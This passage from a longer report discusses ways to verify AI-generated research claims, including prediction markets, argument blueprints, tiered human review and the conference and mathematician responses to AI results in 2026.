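In a prediction market, people could trade a contract that pays $1 if a claim survives a repeat of the experiment. A price of 30 cents means traders think the claim has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving. An editor deciding which claims to check first would also have to consider the harm an error could do. For example, a claim about brake wear that trades at 90 cents may need checking before a claim about parcel labels that trades at 30.

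Human forecasters can be good at this, as the replication project described earlier showed. But contracts pay out only if somebody repeats the experiment. If scientists repeat only the claims that traders doubt, traders gain nothing by pricing the others accurately. The organisers could solve this by also repeating a few claims chosen at random.

A stricter statistical threshold lets fewer useless methods through. In the earlier example of a thousand useless methods, a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false pass would let through about one instead of 50. But the van company would then need more than 200 van-days on each set of routes, instead of about 100, to have the same chance of detecting the fuel saving.

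Anomaly detection flags results that do not fit the usual pattern. It could have caught the repetitive predictions about *E. coli* genes, but would probably have missed the mistake about YciO, because the predicted function looked plausible. A real breakthrough may also look anomalous, so an editor should treat a flag as a reason to check the work more closely, not to reject it.

The same paper proposes giving each claim a status that shows how thoroughly people or machines have checked it, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering it. A claim might start as unchecked, then pass automatic tests, and then be independently replicated. This would help prevent verification debt.

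### Blueprints

Ma has built a prototype of the earlier proposal that authors publish the structure of their argument alongside the paper. This structure, which Ma calls a blueprint, is a diagram. Its boxes contain claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions and open questions, and its arrows show which boxes support or contradict others.

For the vans, one box would contain the claim that the new routes save 8 per cent of fuel. Arrows would lead to it from the trial data and from the assumption that the drivers followed the routes. A reviewer who doubts that a summer trial predicts winter fuel use can attach a "risk" box to the claim. The author then has to answer the objection, add evidence, or stop marking the claim as supported.

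Ma took the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to plan formal proofs in Lean. Tao and collaborators used it to divide a long proof into small lemmas, so that a person could work on one lemma without understanding the whole argument. Ma hopes reviewers can divide up a paper in the same way, with one person checking a citation while another examines the statistics.

Lean checks each lemma, while "supported" in a blueprint is only the author's opinion. Ma's software warns about circular arguments and claims with nothing supporting them, but it cannot judge the quality of the evidence, so an AI system could produce a neat blueprint for a false claim. Ma acknowledges that blueprints also do not address novelty or importance.

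Blueprints save time only if enough people check the paper. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each checker one hour, it needs more than ten checkers to save time overall. Most papers have about three referees, so blueprints make most sense for results that many others will build on. Ma calls the expected saving a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested, and suggests comparing how quickly and accurately reviewers find errors in blueprints and in ordinary papers.

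### Routing a hundred claims

Suppose an AI research agent gives the delivery company 100 claims after a weekend's work. The company's engineers mark 18 of them as high-stakes, because a mistake could injure someone or cost a lot of money. People have to make this decision, because a claim the agent wrongly marked as low-stakes might never reach a human reviewer.

The table shows an illustrative version of Mo's three depths of review. The hours are for the high-stakes claims only.

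| Claims | Automatic check on all of them | Human review of the high-stakes ones | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 theorems, 2 high-stakes | Lean checks the proofs | A mathematician compares the formal statements with the original questions | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 40 tests on past orders, 6 high-stakes | Software reruns the code with the same seeds | A logistics specialist checks the rival method's tuning and the number of attempts | 6 × 10 = 60 |
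| 25 claims about fuel and safety, 5 high-stakes | An AI checker compares the numbers with the logs | An engineer and a statistician design a road trial and interpret it | 5 × 40 = 200 |
| 15 forecasts and recommendations, 5 high-stakes | An AI checker opens the cited sources | Two managers judge separately, then read an AI critique | 5 × 20 = 100 |

The high-stakes claims take 364 hours. Suppose the automatic checks send 16 of the 82 low-stakes claims back to the agent, leaving 66. A person spends an hour on each of 11 of these chosen at random and on five more that the software flagged, which brings the total to 380 hours. Giving all 100 claims the full review would take 1,740 hours.

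The saving comes with some risk. If six of the 66 remaining low-stakes claims are wrong, a random sample of 11 has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one. If the sample reveals an error, the company should check more claims of the same type. Even so, it will probably accept a few wrong low-stakes claims, which is reasonable only if the engineers judged the stakes correctly.

The stakes can also change, so a claim that was low-stakes while the engineers were comparing routes may need a full review before the company uses it to set prices.

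The reviewers need checking too. The company could add a few claims it knows are wrong and count how many each person catches. It could also measure how many valid claims an AI filter such as OSVERIFY discards. For the fuel and safety claims, people should approve the assumptions before the trial, because even good data cannot verify a claim if the trial tests the wrong thing. Reviewers should also write down their opinions before seeing the AI checker's, so that its answer does not influence them.

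### Rules at a conference

Few laws cover AI-assisted research. Mo notes that scientific papers fall outside the high-risk categories of the European Union's AI Act, so preprint servers, journals and conferences make most of the rules. For example, Ma reports that in October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before they can be posted, because AI had made them quick and easy to write.

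STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced stricter rules for its 2027 edition. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author can submit at most five papers. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

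Public submission makes careless work riskier for the author's reputation, since colleagues can see papers that the conference later rejects. The video is a weak test of understanding, because someone could read out an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers cannot question the presenter. A short live interview would be a better test but would take up reviewers' time.

Submissions roughly doubled despite the rules, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the conference's public list for 2027, as of November 2026. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention. A limit of five papers restrains only the most prolific authors, so the total can still double if more people submit one or two. Submissions might have risen even more without the rules.

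### Mathematicians and the AI companies

Mathematicians have also tried to influence how companies announce results. Sixteen researchers spent eight months writing the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*. They published it on 2 June 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance problem. The declaration had more than 130 signatories at publication (Gizmodo, *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*) and more than 3,000 by the end of August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

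The Declaration, as quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), lets mathematicians decide whether and how to use AI but makes them responsible for keeping the discipline healthy. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The Declaration objects to companies that use published research without consent and announce results through press releases instead of peer-reviewed journals. However, an open letter cannot bind a company, and OpenAI also announced its August and October results before peer review.

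A smaller group then gave OpenAI direct advice. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the company was consulting outside mathematicians. It had first approached some of them about joining an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

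AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey. Its recommendations depend mainly on whether a person understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company should meet more conditions and pay for work towards understanding it. A label stating whether anyone understands a result would give readers information that Lean's check does not.

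OpenAI published its October results a week later. The table compares AGMAI's main requests with the release, as OpenAI and Leech and colleagues describe it.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continues, and calls such testing important; is working towards releasing the model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository; is exploring community-hosted ones |
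| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of manuscripts, with more to come |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Prompts and summaries for ten results; an average computing figure |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
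| Fund human understanding, with existing non-profit institutions allocating the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

The Association for Human Mathematics, a campaigning group, complained that OpenAI had ignored the central request, which was to stop testing. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," AHM (2026) wrote. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested proofs of his strange identities. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

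The Association is right that OpenAI rejected the first request, but the company partly met most of AGMAI's other requests, and a week was too short to formalise everything or find a new host for the papers. OpenAI's decision to publish the prompts for only ten results is harder to explain, since it presumably had the rest on file.

### Who should pay for the checking

AI-written mathematics can cost less to produce than to read. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If a specialist earning $75 an hour spends 20 hours reading one, the reading costs $1,500. At 20 hours per paper, reading one paper on each of the 372 problems would take about four years of full-time work.

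AGMAI proposes that the companies do the literature searches, rewriting and formalisation before release, instead of leaving them to mathematicians, and then fund the work of understanding the results. This would give a company a reason to release fewer, better papers, because it could no longer leave volunteers to deal with the bad ones. The risk is that companies would decide, through their funding, which mathematics people study. AGMAI therefore proposes that non-profit institutions that already distribute research funding choose who receives the money.

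This works less well for individuals. A doctoral student can generate a paper with a cheap subscription but cannot pay a specialist to read it. Mo acknowledges that heavy documentation requirements could concentrate AI-assisted research in rich institutions, and suggests subsidies for academic researchers and exemptions for exploratory work. A student can still put in effort instead of money, by recording a video, publishing the logs or drawing up a blueprint.

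But making authors do more does not by itself produce more reviewers. A university that rewards only new papers gives its staff little reason to spend a month checking someone else's. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends adjusting academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and crediting people for taking part in large collaborations. It also notes that many of its recommendations may temporarily add to the workload of academic staff. Funders could reduce that burden by paying for reviewing time, as they already pay for laboratory time.

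### Putting the designs to the test

The strongest evidence is for individual parts of these systems. Lean reliably rejects invalid proofs, AI filters reduce the number of invalid solutions that people have to read, and human forecasters can often predict which findings will replicate. ICLR's search for invented references, described earlier, used a tiered system on a large scale. But whether a reference exists usually has a clear answer, so the search's success is only weak evidence that a tiered system would catch an unfair comparison or a badly designed trial.

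A journal could test tiered review by planting known errors in a set of papers. It would send half the papers through tiered review and half through ordinary review, allow the same number of reviewer hours for each half, and count the errors each method caught. It should also count the valid papers each method rejected, because a method that rejected every paper would catch every error.

The new conference rules need a similar comparison. STOC required a video from everyone, so the organisers have no group without videos for comparison. NeurIPS has experimented on its own reviewing, and a conference could also test its video rule. It could require videos from a random half of its authors, then question a sample from both halves to see which half understood their papers better.
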